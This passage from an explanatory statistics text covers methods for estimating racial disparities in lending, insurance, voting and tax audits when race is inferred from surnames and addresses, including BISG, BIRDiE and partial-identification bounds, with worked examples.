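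The true value lay between the two estimates for Black and Hispanic mortgage applicants, but this is not always so. For the lender with two neighbourhoods, the estimates of 18.4 and 46 points are both above the true 10. Auditors can reasonably assume that the truth lies between the estimates only if they have other grounds to believe that the advantaged group does better than its neighbours and that its members live where approval rates are higher.

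## Using an inferred label as a regression variable

An auditor who wants to adjust for income or experience often puts the inferred label into a regression as if it were recorded. Colorado's draft rule for life insurers, published in September 2023, would require this. As Xin and colleagues describe it, an insurer would infer each applicant's race with BIFSG, then regress approvals and premiums on inferred race, age, gender, tobacco use, and policy type and amount. A gap that was statistically significant and larger than a set threshold would trigger further tests.

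### Errors unrelated to the outcome

Suppose first that the labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same true group. Let p₊ be the share of people labelled +1 who really are +1, and p₋ the share of people labelled −1 who really are −1. The true label z then averages p₊ − (1 − p₊) = 2p₊ − 1 among people labelled +1, and 1 − 2p₋ among people labelled −1. The difference between these averages is 2(p₊ + p₋ − 1). Since each unit of z is worth γ, the regression finds

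estimated gap = 2γ · (p₊ + p₋ − 1)

In the salary example, the true gap is 6 (thousand). Assume for now that experience is unrelated to true group among employees with the same inferred label. If 90 per cent of the labels of each kind are right, the estimated gap is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. If 80 per cent are right, it is 3.6, and if the labels come from a coin toss, it is zero. If most of the labels were wrong, the estimated gap would change sign.

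This shrinkage towards zero is called attenuation. *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation* (Aigner, 1973) analyses it for a two-valued variable. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but leaves it centred on 3.6. The smaller gap is also harder to detect. With 80 per cent of labels right, the auditor needs about three times as many employees as with true labels to have the same chance of a statistically significant result.

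Attenuation is worse when one group is small. For example, if 900 of 1,000 employees belong to the favoured group and a method labels 80 per cent of each group correctly, it gives the label "other" to 80 of the 100 people who belong there and to 180 who do not. Only 31 per cent of those labels are right, compared with 97 per cent of the 740 "favoured" labels. The estimated gap is 6 × (0.31 + 0.97 − 1), or about 1.7, although the method is as accurate for each person as the one that gave 3.6.

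### What the other features do

The assumption about experience rarely holds. It is more natural to assume that the method mislabels a random 20 per cent of each group. Experience then still helps predict true group among people with the same inferred label, because the favoured group averages two more years of it. The regression therefore attributes part of the gap to experience. In the salary example, with groups of equal size, the estimated gap falls from 3.6 to 3.1, and the estimated value of a year of experience is 2.41 instead of 2.

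Abel (2018), in *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors*, derives the same pattern for ordinary random measurement error. The coefficient on the mismeasured variable shrinks further when the regression includes other variables, and their coefficients shift too.

For two groups of equal size and random errors, the regression recovers a fraction of the gap equal to

λ(1 − R²) / (1 − λ²R²)

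where λ is twice the accuracy minus one (0.6 here) and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the recorded features predict. In the salary example R² is 0.2 and the fraction is 0.52. If postcode, school and employment gaps brought R² up to 0.9, the fraction would be 0.09, and an auditor would estimate a gap of 0.5 where the true one is 6. With true labels, the same features would do no such harm.

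### Errors related to the outcome

Misclassification is differential if the errors are related to the outcome among people of the same true group. Using addresses to infer the label can easily cause this, since address is also related to what people earn or pay.

Among employees with ten years of experience, the two groups are equally common. Suppose again that 80 per cent of each group get the right label, and that within each true group, people labelled "favoured" earn 5 more than people labelled "other", because the better paid live in areas where the favoured group is common. The favoured group gets the "favoured" label 60 percentage points more often, which accounts for 5 × 0.6 = 3 of the true gap of 6. The other 3 is the gap between members of different groups who have the same label. Comparing people by inferred label therefore gives a gap of 5 + 3 × 0.6 = 6.8, which is more than the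 true gap. If people labelled "favoured" earned 5 less instead, the comparison would give 0.4, although the labels would be just as accurate.

### More than two groups

With several groups, the errors can be summarised in a confusion matrix, a table that counts people by true group and by inferred group. Xin and colleagues show that each coefficient on an inferred group is, apart from sampling error and any differential misclassification, a mixture:

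coefficient for inferred group j = Σ (share of people labelled j who belong to k) · βₖ

The sum runs over all true groups k, and βₖ is the average outcome in group k. If a quarter of the people labelled Black are White, the White average has a weight of one quarter in the "Black" coefficient.

They also prove that mixing cannot increase the overall spread of predicted outcomes if two conditions hold. Neutrality requires the number of people given each label to equal the number who belong to that group. Detailed balance requires that, for every pair of groups, the same number of people are mislabelled in each direction. A rescaled confusion matrix is then symmetric with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so multiplying the group differences by it cannot make them larger overall.

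For mixing alone, the conclusion holds without either condition. Each coefficient is an average of the true group effects of the people with that label, and these averages cannot vary more than the effects themselves.

Labelling errors can widen the gap between two groups even when they reduce the overall spread. Suppose three groups pay average premiums of 30, 31 and 40, and a fifth of the people labelled as the second group belong to the third. If the other labels are right, the second group's estimated average is 0.8 × 31 + 0.2 × 40 = 32.8, and its gap with the first group grows from 1 to 2.8. This happens even though the errors are unrelated to the premium within each true group. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists the idea that measurement error only weakens associations as a common misperception because of such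 cases.

### The North Carolina test

To see what happens with real names and addresses, Xin and colleagues used the records of 1,851,858 North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. All held driving licences and lived in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters. The researchers labelled each voter with the race to which BIFSG assigned the highest probability.

They had no record of what the voters paid for car insurance, so they assigned each voter the average monthly quote for their ZIP code, age group and gender. The quotes came from a price-comparison website and were for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit, minimum cover and a 2017 Honda Accord. Any racial gap in these premiums must therefore come from differences in ZIP code, age group or gender.

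Overall, 81 per cent of the labels were right. Of the people labelled Black, 73.9 per cent were Black, which the published confusion matrix reports as the accuracy for Black voters. BIFSG correctly labelled only 280,480 of the 433,825 Black voters, or 65 per cent, and labelled most of the rest White. It labelled 140,072 Black voters White but only 82,036 White voters Black, although Xin and colleagues describe the errors between the two groups as comparatively balanced.

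Readers can check the mixture formula by hand. The second column below shows how many more dollars per month each group paid than White voters, based on reported race.

| Reported race | Premium above White average | Share of people labelled Black | Share of people labelled White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.655 | 73.9% | 10.7% |
| White | 0 | 21.6% | 86.1% |
| Hispanic | 3.546 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
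| Asian | 2.041 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Others | 2.533 | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Weighted average | | 2.084 | 0.372 |

Mixing alone would therefore give a Black–White gap of 2.084 − 0.372 = 1.712, about a third less than the true 2.655. Xin and colleagues obtained the same figure by replacing each voter's premium with the average for their reported race and regressing these averages on the inferred labels. This removes all premium differences between people of the same race, so the labelling errors cannot be related to those differences.

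When they used the actual premiums, the gap was 3.421, or 29 per cent too large. The next table gives the results for every group, again in dollars a month above White voters. The last two columns control for age, gender and the ZIP code's median family income, poverty and unemployment.

| | Reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race | Reported race, with controls | Inferred race, with controls |
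|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.655 | 1.712 | 3.421 | 1.736 | 2.272 |
| Hispanic | 3.546 | 2.524 | 3.323 | 1.081 | 1.137 |
| Asian | 2.041 | 1.677 | 1.765 | 1.180 | 1.183 |
| Others | 2.533 | 1.330 | 2.928 | 1.342 | 1.386 |

Mixing reduced the Black–White gap by 0.94, and differential misclassification increased it by 1.71. The controls reduced the gap under both kinds of label, but the estimate from inferred race was still 31 per cent too large. For the other three groups, the estimates with controls were within about 5 per cent of the benchmark. They were close because the errors happened to offset each other, not because the labels were accurate. Only 20 per cent of the people labelled "Others" belonged in that category.

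### How location affects both the label and the price

BIFSG relies partly on addresses, so the people it labels Black are more concentrated in mostly Black areas than Black voters are, as with the thresholded estimates for mortgage applicants. If premiums are higher in those areas, some of the difference between areas appears as a difference between races when the regression uses the inferred labels.

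Xin and colleagues looked for this pattern across the 100 ZIP codes. They calculated how many more Black voters each ZIP code had than it would with the racial make-up of the whole sample. For every 100 extra Black voters, the number labelled Black rose by about 122. BIFSG undercounted Black voters by 541 in the average ZIP code but overcounted them in ZIP codes with more than about 2,400 extra Black voters. For every 100 extra White voters, the number labelled White rose by 118. Controlling for income, poverty and unemployment weakened both relationships but did not remove them.

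They then took the part of each voter's premium that reported race did not explain and summed it by ZIP code and race. For Black voters, the total was higher in ZIP codes with more extra Black voters, as the explanation requires. For White voters, it was lower in ZIP codes with more extra White voters.

Labelling errors that an area's racial make-up did not predict were also related to premiums, though the evidence for Black voters was only moderately strong. Among White voters, premiums were higher where BIFSG assigned the label White more often than the area's make-up would predict. This alone would narrow the estimated gap, so the concentration of labels in segregated areas more likely explains why the estimated gap was too large.

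The size of the overstatement may differ in other audits. Premiums in this dataset vary only by location, age and gender, and location also helps determine the label. A real insurer's prices also depend on driving records and other personal details, so location would explain a smaller share of the variation in price.

### Lending studies with errors in both directions

Studies of lending have found that using inferred race can make racial gaps look too large or too small. Xin and colleagues cite two mortgage studies in which the gaps looked too large. Baines and Courchane wrote one in 2014 for a trade association of consumer lenders. The other is Zhang (2018), *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*. Zhang, an economist at the federal agency that supervises national banks, still recommended giving each borrower the most probable race according to BISG, because this measured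 gaps in mortgage prices more accurately than the methods then in use. Voicu, who proposed BIFSG, found that mortgage gaps could also look too small, depending on how the proxy was used in the regression.

In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) found that BISG greatly understated how much less often small-business lenders approved Black applicants than others. They studied about 12,000 applicants to Lendio, an online loan marketplace, between 2017 and 2019. Race was not recorded, so they inferred it from LinkedIn photographs using a classifier and manual checks. The estimated approval gap was 2.3 percentage points using the photograph-based labels, but only 1.3 points using BISG.

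The photographs measure how other people are likely to see an applicant, so they are an imperfect benchmark. Among Paycheck Protection Program borrowers who had reported their race, the correlation with self-reported Black race was 0.87 for the photographs and 0.52 for BISG.

Greenwald and colleagues suggest that regulation contributes to the understatement. A lender that expects regulators to use BISG can narrow the measured gap by approving more applicants whom BISG labels Black, whether or not they are Black. In support, they found that the measure understated the gap more for banks than for online lenders, which regulators generally supervise less closely.

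But ordinary attenuation could account for most of the understatement. If BISG labels about as many people Black as there are Black borrowers, a correlation of 0.52 between true and inferred labels makes the estimated gap about 52 per cent of the true one. Here the estimated gap of 1.3 points is 57 per cent of the true gap of 2.3. The difference between types of lender is therefore better evidence than the size of the understatement that lenders respond to BISG.

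Better labels would reduce mixing. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, present a commercial model that combines the spelling of names with census data on neighbourhoods. In a test on 981,288 voters, it labelled 17.8 per cent of non-White voters as White, while BISG mislabelled 28.0 per cent. The model still infers race partly from neighbourhood characteristics, so its remaining errors could also be related to local prices or incomes.

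### Using the probability instead of the label

An auditor can also put the proxy probability itself into the regression. The CFPB did not explain in its 2014 report how it turned probabilities into estimates of disparity, and Zhang assumed that it used this method.

The method can correct attenuation. Suppose half the employees in the salary example have an 80 per cent probability of belonging to the favoured group and the other half have a 20 per cent probability. If the two halves have the same experience, their average pay differs by 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. The regression divides this by 0.6, the difference in probability, and recovers the gap of 6.

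*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) proves that this works for approval rates under two main conditions. The probabilities must be calibrated, and the outcome must be unrelated to the proxies among people of the same group. Adding a feature to the regression that was not used to calculate the probabilities undoes some of the correction. If the firm's auditor controls for experience but calculates the probabilities without it, and the errors are random within each group, the estimated gap is 5.2.

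Violating the second condition can cause much larger errors. In the earlier example of a lender with two neighbourhoods, approval rates were 73 per cent in the rich area and 27 per cent in the poor one, and the probabilities of belonging to group a were 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing the difference of 46 points by 0.4 gives an impossible gap of 115 points, when the true disparity was 10 points. The regression attributed the whole difference between the neighbourhoods to group membership and then scaled it up.

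Fisher and colleagues describe simulations by Pace that show the same contrast. When a simulated lender charged a fee based directly on race, regression on BISG probabilities estimated the racial gap in fees without noticeable bias. When the fee depended on the median income of the applicant's neighbourhood, the estimate was materially biased.

### Removing a gap between inferred groups

An organisation that finds a gap between inferred groups may adjust its decisions until the gap disappears. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) gives two counterexamples showing that this need not make the decisions fair to the true groups. The paper defines fairness as demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups.

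In their first example, two equally common groups have scores between 0 and 1. In group +, 80 per cent of people have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the rest have scores between 0.75 and 1. In group −, 60 per cent have scores between 0.5 and 0.75, and the rest have scores between 0.75 and 1. The most accurate rule labels everyone with a score up to 0.5 as + and everyone else as −, and it is right for 90 per cent of people.

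Adding 0.3 to the scores of people labelled + and subtracting 0.2 from the others spreads both inferred groups evenly between 0.3 and 0.8. An audit based on the inferred labels would find no difference. Yet 40 per cent of the true group + are in the lower half of the new range, compared with 60 per cent of the true group −. The true group − averaged 0.35 higher than the true group + before the adjustment and averages 0.05 lower after it.

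The second example uses a formula that is fair when it is given true labels. Scores in group + are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those in group − between 0.5 and 1. The formula turns a score x into 0.75x + 0.25 for group + and 1.5x − 0.5 for group −, so that both groups are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1. If the organisation has to guess the groups, it will label everybody above 0.5 as −. This includes half of group +, whose scores will then be converted with the wrong formula. As a result, half of group − gets at least 0.625, but only a quarter of group + does.

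These examples rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show how often the problem occurs or how large it tends to be. In both, the inferred label is the best possible guess from the available score, so a different classifier would not help unless it had more information.

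## Using surnames as an instrument and letting outcomes update the label

Regression on proxy probabilities failed for the lender with two neighbourhoods because it treated the difference between the areas as an effect of group membership. An auditor can avoid that mistake by comparing only people who live in the same area. Their proxy probabilities still differ because their surnames do, and a surname is much less likely than an address to affect who gets a loan.

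McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, turned this idea into a method called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), in which a person's surname serves as the instrument for their race. In economics, an instrument is a variable that is related to the outcome only through the quantity under study.

### Two assumptions about names

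The weighted estimate is correct if race adds no information about the outcome once surname, place and covariates (other recorded features) are known. BIRDiE exchanges the roles of race and surname. It requires that surname add no information about the outcome once race, place and covariates are known. With Y for the outcome, R for race, S for surname, G for place and X for covariates, the two assumptions are

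weighted estimate: Y ⊥ R | S, G, X

BIRDiE: Y ⊥ S | R, G, X

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".

McCartan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a manager who dislikes certain names and reviews job applications that show names and addresses but not race. If the auditor's proxies include everything the manager saw, race adds no information about the decision, and the weighted estimate is correct. BIRDiE fails because two applicants of the same race from the same area fare differently if their surnames differ.

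Now suppose the firm removes names from the applications before the manager reads them. A surname can no longer influence the manager, so BIRDiE's assumption is plausible. The weighted estimate fails if applicants of different races with the same surname and address differ in something the manager values but the auditor's file doesn't record, such as work experience.

BIRDiE's assumption is easier to believe than the weighted estimate's for outcomes with many causes. For party registration, BIRDiE requires White voters named Smith and White voters named Thomas in the same area to be equally likely to register as Democrats. The weighted estimate requires Black and White voters named Smith in the same area to be equally likely to do so, which is hard to accept anywhere in the American South.

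### Solving for the group averages

Within one place, BIRDiE's assumption makes the average outcome for each surname a mixture of the group averages:

average outcome for surname s = Σ P(R=r | s, place) · (average outcome of group r in that place)

The sum runs over all groups. The auditor can compute the left-hand side from the file, and BISG supplies the probabilities. The group averages are unknown, but they are the same for every surname, so each additional surname adds an equation without adding an unknown.

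Take a single town with two groups, a and b, and two surnames.

| | Applicants | Share in group a | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archer | 100 | 80% | 64 |
| Bell | 100 | 20% | 46 |

If a and b also stand for the groups' approval rates, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.64

0.2a + 0.8b = 0.46

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.6(a − b) = 0.18, so the gap is 30 percentage points, with approval rates of 70 per cent in group a and 40 per cent in group b. The weighted estimate from the same table is 60.4 − 49.6 = 10.8 points. Assigning everyone to their most probable group gives 18 points.

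An auditor cannot tell from the file alone which figure is right. If the lender approved 64 per cent of Archers and 46 per cent of Bells purely because of their names, the table would look the same and the true gap would be 10.8. McCartan and colleagues prove that, within a place, the two approaches always disagree unless the proxies separate the groups perfectly or the weighted estimate shows no gap. An auditor therefore has to decide how names could affect the outcome before choosing a method, and a larger sample does not help decide this.

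Their identification theorem gives the general condition for a unique solution. The probabilities form a matrix with a row for each surname and a column for each group. The matrix must have rank equal to the number of groups, so that no column is a linear combination of the others, and the equations must be consistent. With two groups, two surnames with different probabilities are enough.

Additional surnames offer a partial check. If half the people called Cole belong to group a, the approval rate for Coles should be 55 per cent. If the rate differs from this by more than sampling error, the assumption or the probabilities are wrong. A rate of 55 per cent would not prove them right, because a lender that favoured names in proportion to how typical they are of group a would also produce it.

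The probabilities also have to differ enough to give a precise estimate. If Archers were 52 per cent group a and Bells 48 per cent, the auditor would divide the difference in approval rates by 0.04 instead of 0.6. One point of sampling error in that difference would move the estimated gap by 25 points.

To estimate a group's overall average, the auditor averages the group's estimates from all places, weighting each by the share of the group living there. McCartan and colleagues prove that this method, with an ordinary regression run in each place, is unbiased if the assumptions hold. But in places with few people, it can produce impossible estimates. If the two surnames happened to have approval rates of 70 and 10 per cent, the estimates would be 90 per cent for group a and −10 per cent for group b.

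### How the outcome updates the label

BIRDiE rules out such results by fitting a model in which the group rates must be valid probabilities. Its main fitting procedure is an EM algorithm, which alternates between computing label probabilities and refitting the model with those probabilities as weights.

The algorithm needs starting values for the group rates, and the weighted estimates of 60.4 and 49.6 per cent will do. It then updates each person's proxy probability by Bayes' rule:

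updated probability of r ∝ P(person's outcome | r, place, covariates) · proxy probability of r

For an approved Archer, this gives 0.604 × 0.8 = 0.483 for group a and 0.496 × 0.2 = 0.099 for group b. Dividing 0.483 by the total raises the probability of group a from 80 to 83.0 per cent. The algorithm then recalculates the group rates, weighting everybody by the updated probabilities. It repeats both steps until the rates settle, always updating the original proxy probabilities so that it doesn't count the outcome twice.

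| | Archer, approved | Archer, rejected | Bell, approved | Bell, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 64 | 36 | 46 | 54 |
| Probability of group a from proxies | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| After the first update | 83.0% | 75.9% | 23.3% | 16.4% |
| After the last update | 87.5% | 66.7% | 30.4% | 11.1% |

The estimated gap rises from 10.8 points to 17.7 after one round and 22.0 after two, and it converges on 30. (BIRDiE also includes a prior, which the example ignores.)

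Applying the weighted estimate to the final probabilities gives the same answer as BIRDiE. For example, group a has 0.875 × 64 + 0.304 × 46 = 70 approvals among 100 applicants. When the outcome is one of the proxies, it cannot vary among people with the same proxies, which removes the weighted estimate's usual source of error.

The user decides how much the group rates can vary between places. Using a single set of rates for the whole country ignores local differences, but estimating separate rates for every neighbourhood leaves too little data for each. In the 2024 version of their paper, McCartan and colleagues recommend a mixed-effects model, which pulls the estimates for small places towards the overall pattern.

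### Comparing people with the same credit record

The basic method estimates the demographic disparity. To compare people with similar credit records, an auditor can treat each combination of credit band and decision as a separate outcome, such as "good credit, approved". BIRDiE estimates how common each combination is in each group. Dividing the estimate for an approved combination by the share of the group in that credit band gives the group's approval rate within the band.

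If there are many combinations, McCartan and colleagues suggest first running BIRDiE with the credit band as the outcome, then using the updated probabilities as inputs to a second run on approvals. Either way, surname must be unrelated to credit records as well as to decisions, given race and place. The outcome must also be categorical, so an auditor of salaries would need to sort them into bands or extend the model.

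### The test on North Carolina voters

North Carolina's voter register records both party and race, so McCartan and colleagues could compare each estimate with the true gap. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among White voters. The next table shows the estimates of this gap. The county figures come from the 2025 journal version, and the block figures come from the 2024 version, which used a random sample of one million voters.

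| | BISG with county | BISG with census block |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted estimate | 16.8 | 24.1 |
| Most probable race | 26.5 | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE, separate rates for each place | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| BIRDiE, mixed-effects model | 48.8 | 48.5 |
| Recorded race | 54.6 | 54.6 |

With block-level probabilities, BIRDiE reduced the error by 80 per cent, from 30.5 points to 6.1. More precise addresses improved the weighted estimate by about 7 points but made almost no difference to BIRDiE. An auditor who uses BIRDiE therefore has less reason to collect more personal data to guess each person's race more accurately.

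However, updating the block-level probabilities with the outcome, party registration, raised the share of voters whose most probable race was correct from 79.6 to 82.9 per cent. McCartan and colleagues urge caution about publishing such probabilities.

They also estimated party registration separately for people who had and had not voted in 2020, which tests how well the methods work when another variable is held fixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error in the estimated distribution was about 0.05 for both versions of BIRDiE, compared with 0.20 for the weighted estimate and 0.15 for labels based on the most probable race.

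### Who claims the mortgage interest deduction

American homeowners can deduct mortgage interest from their taxable income only if they itemise their deductions, which about one in ten taxpayers do. The tax authority does not record race, so McCartan and colleagues applied BIRDiE to a random tenth of 2019 returns (about 17.1 million), using the main filer's surname and ZIP code.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
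|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share claiming the deduction | 10.6% | 6.5% | 4.6% | 12% |
| Average deduction among claimants | $13,500 | $9,700 | $13,000 | $17,300 |
| Average over all filers | $1,400 | $600 | $600 | $2,100 |

Black and Hispanic filers thus deducted the same amount on average, because a larger share of Black filers claimed the deduction but Hispanic claimants deducted more each. McCartan and colleagues then calculated how many filers of each race would claim if mortgage holders of every race did so at the White rate. Lower home ownership could account for the low Black claim rate. The Hispanic rate was 2.5 points lower than this calculation predicted, so other factors, such as having few other deductions to itemise, may also matter.

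No recorded labels exist to check these figures against. The model also used large areas. According to the 2024 version, BISG used 28,880 ZIP code areas, but BIRDiE estimated claim rates for only 1,961 larger areas, most with about 100,000 residents, so that each had enough returns. If filers of the same race claim more often in the richer ZIP codes of an area, part of that difference will appear in the estimates as a difference between races, as in the example of the two neighbourhoods.

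*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that BIRDiE did well on party registration but overestimated racial gaps in two outcomes that depend strongly on geography. BIRDiE lets outcomes vary by place, but only between the places that its outcome model distinguishes.

### When surnames do predict the outcome

Discrimination by name violates BIRDiE's assumption even when it favours the disadvantaged group, which Greenwald and colleagues suspect happens in response to regulators. Suppose the lender in the example approves ten more Bells, two from group a and eight from group b. The true gap falls from 30 points to 24. BIRDiE's estimate falls from 30 to 13.3, because it divides the remaining 8-point difference between the surnames by 0.6.

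National origin is a more common problem. The census category "Asian" includes people with Chinese, Indian, Filipino and Vietnamese surnames, groups that differ in income and in where they live. In Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez's test on pandemic loans, BIRDiE came closest of seven methods to the true Black–White gap in the use of online lenders. It ranked fourth on each of the three gaps involving Asian borrowers, which they attribute to differences by country of origin.

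McCartan and colleagues propose sorting surnames into finer ethnic groups and adding the surname group to the model as a covariate. Surname then has to be unrelated to the outcome only among people of the same race, place and surname group. For North Carolina they formed nine groups, mainly from birthplaces and ancestry in the 1930 census. Voters with names like Smith and Brown were slightly less likely to be Democrats than others of the same race in the same county, so surname was not entirely unrelated to party within race and county. But adding the groups changed the estimated party shares by only 1.0 point on average and 3.6 at most.

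That result is reassuring only as far as the groups capture real differences in origin. The groups are crude, with Wilson and Thomas as the two most common names in the South Asian group. The remedy also doesn't help if a lender treats two names in the same group differently.

Marriage violates the assumption in another way. Most American women who marry men take their husband's surname, so an Asian woman who marries a White man called Smith usually becomes a Smith. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, examined voter files from six states that record race. Among Asian women who appeared to live with a partner, 35 per cent of those with White partners were registered as Democrats rather than Republicans, compared with 52 per cent of those with Asian partners. Surname therefore predicts party even among Asian women in the same county.

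In these files, 13 per cent of Asian women share the surname of a partner of another race. In the three states that record party, BIRDiE estimated that Asian women were 9.4 points more likely than Asian men to be Democrats, when the true difference was 5.2. Dasanaike's formula for the bias that married surnames cause in the weighted estimate predicts only 1.4 of the 4.2 excess points. The rest of the error probably arises because BIRDiE magnifies differences between surnames.

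Where a woman's middle name appeared to be her maiden name, Dasanaike used it in place of her married surname, which reduced the excess to 2.8 points. Also leaving out the surnames of other women who shared a surname with their partner reduced it to 1.2 points, but made the estimated gender gap in turnout among Black voters less accurate, because those surnames held useful information about race. An auditor who reports results by race and sex should therefore calculate them with and without married surnames.

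### When the probabilities are wrong

BIRDiE also inherits the errors of BISG. Suppose census tables put group a's share at 80 per cent of Archers and 20 per cent of Bells, but the true shares among this lender's applicants are 70 and 30. With the same group approval rates as before, the lender approves 61 per cent of Archers and 49 per cent of Bells. BIRDiE divides the 12-point difference by 0.6 and estimates a gap of 20 points instead of 30. If the true shares were 90 and 10, it would estimate 40. If they were 85 and 25, it would still estimate 30, because the tables would understate both shares by 5 points.

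Chasalow and colleagues also ran BIRDiE on the probabilities from their list-based BISG, and the disparities were nearly identical to those from ordinary BISG.

McCartan and colleagues derive an approximate limit on how far small errors in the probabilities can shift the estimate, given the total size of those errors. The auditor has to choose that size, and more data will not necessarily reduce the shift. McCartan and colleagues also recommend checking the estimates against a small random survey in which people state their race.

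Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use labelled data of this kind in the proxy itself. Besides contextual BISG, they propose a machine-learning model that predicts race from the outcome, the ordinary proxy probabilities and other features. This model learns the link between race and outcome from recorded labels, so it does not need surname to act as an instrument. Contextual BISG assumes that, within each race, surname is unrelated to both outcome and place, so married surnames and national origin can bias it too.

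## Bounds on the gap, and what a labelled sample adds

The weighted estimate and BIRDiE can give very different estimates of the gap from the same data, because each relies on an assumption about surnames that the data cannot confirm. An auditor who trusts neither assumption can compute the full set of gaps compatible with the data. Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data would give only a range for the gap, not a single value.

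### Two datasets that nobody can join

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) starts with two datasets, neither of which links groups to outcomes. One, such as a lender's file, links proxies to outcomes, and the other, such as the census, links proxies to groups.

Within one area, the auditor therefore knows p, group a's share of the applicants, and m, the share of applicants whom the lender approved. The missing number is the share who both belong to a and got approval. It cannot be larger than p or m. If p and m add up to more than 1, the two sets of people must overlap by at least p + m − 1. So

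max(0, p + m − 1) ≤ share approved and in group a ≤ min(p, m)

These limits are known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Here they are for the lender with two neighbourhoods, each with 100 applicants.

| | Group a's share (p) | Approved (m) | Fewest approvals for a | Most approvals for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich area | 70% | 73% | 43 | 70 |
| Poor area | 30% | 27% | 0 | 27 |
| Both areas | 50% | 50% | 43 | 97 |

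Group a has 100 members, so its approval rate is between 43 and 97 per cent. The lender approved 100 people, which leaves 57 approvals for the 100 members of group b at the lower bound and 3 at the upper. The disparity could therefore be anything from −14 to +94 percentage points. This range includes the true value of 10, the weighted estimate of 18.4 and the thresholded estimate of 46.

For the gap to be −14, the lender would have to reject only members of a in the rich area and approve only members of b in the poor area. This is far-fetched, but nothing in the two datasets contradicts it.

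Within an area, the distance between the two limits equals the share of group a, group b, the approved or the rejected, whichever is smallest. In both areas the smallest share is 27 per cent. Good proxies therefore divide people into cells where one group or one decision is rare. Without addresses, the range for this lender would be −100 to +100.

### Sharp bounds and what narrows them

Kallus and colleagues prove that the range is sharp, meaning that every value inside it and no value outside it fits some assignment of outcomes to groups that reproduces both datasets. With two groups the proof is short, because any approval not assigned to a is assigned to b. The assignment that gives a the fewest approvals therefore gives b the most, so both extremes can occur together.

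With three or more groups, the possible disparities depend on one another, since an approval that goes to a Black applicant cannot also go to an Asian one. To account for this, Kallus and colleagues choose a weight for each disparity, use linear programming to find the largest possible weighted sum under linear constraints, and repeat this for many sets of weights. The resulting limits enclose the combinations of disparities that the data allow.

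The range shrinks to a single value if, for every value of the proxies, either everybody belongs to the same group or everybody gets the same outcome. It also does so if group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same proxies, as the weighted estimate assumes. A weaker assumption is smoothness, meaning that among people with the same outcome, those with similar incomes have similar probabilities of belonging to each group. An auditor cannot test this with two separate datasets, but may have reason to believe it.

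Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, by White, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. The proxies were county, income, or both. When they compared each group with the other two combined, every range contained both the true disparity and zero. Adding income to county barely narrowed the ranges, and a larger file would have made little difference because sampling error was already small.

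With income as the only proxy, assuming smoothness narrowed the bounds somewhat. The resulting bounds implied that lenders approved White applicants more often than Black applicants, or about as often, but left the size of any gap very uncertain. Kallus and colleagues used the strictest smoothness assumption that the data did not contradict, so a looser one would have narrowed the bounds less.

The method was more informative in a study of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients. Kallus and colleagues fitted a dosing formula to the records of 4,891 patients and asked how often it recommended a high dose to patients who needed one. They then split the records in half and treated race as known in only one half. Using variants of two genes as proxies, they could conclude from the range that the formula missed this need more often in Asian patients than in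 others. When they added current medications to the proxies, they could also conclude that it recognised the need more often in Black patients than in the other two groups combined, although the comparison between Black and White patients remained unclear.

The genetic variants worked well as proxies because they are related to race and strongly predict the right dose. A lender seldom has a proxy this good.

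### Racial disparities in tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, needed a narrower range than these bounds could give. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about 0.54 per cent of returns for 2014, and about 12 per cent of taxpayers are Black. From these figures alone, the audited taxpayers could all be Black or all be non-Black, so the audit rate for Black taxpayers could be anywhere from 0.6 percentage points below the rate for other taxpayers to 4.4 points above it. Names and addresses narrow this range, but Elzayn and colleagues report that the bounds of Kallus and colleagues still did not show which group the IRS audited more.

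They therefore added an assumption about the direction of two relationships. Let Y be 1 for an audited taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, let B be 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, and let b be the proxy probability of being Black. If D is the true disparity and the probabilities are calibrated, then in a large sample

weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

regression on b = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

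The covariance in the first line is positive if Black taxpayers are audited more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same proxy probability. The covariance in the second line is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with more typically Black names and addresses are audited more often. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the regression estimate is too high, so the true gap lies between them. When both are negative, the true gap still lies between them, but the weighted estimate is too high and the regression estimate is too low.

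If the signs differ, the true gap lies outside the range. This happens with the two-neighbourhood lender, where members of group a do worse than their neighbours but live where approval rates are higher. Both estimates, 18.4 and 115 points, are above the true gap of 10 points.

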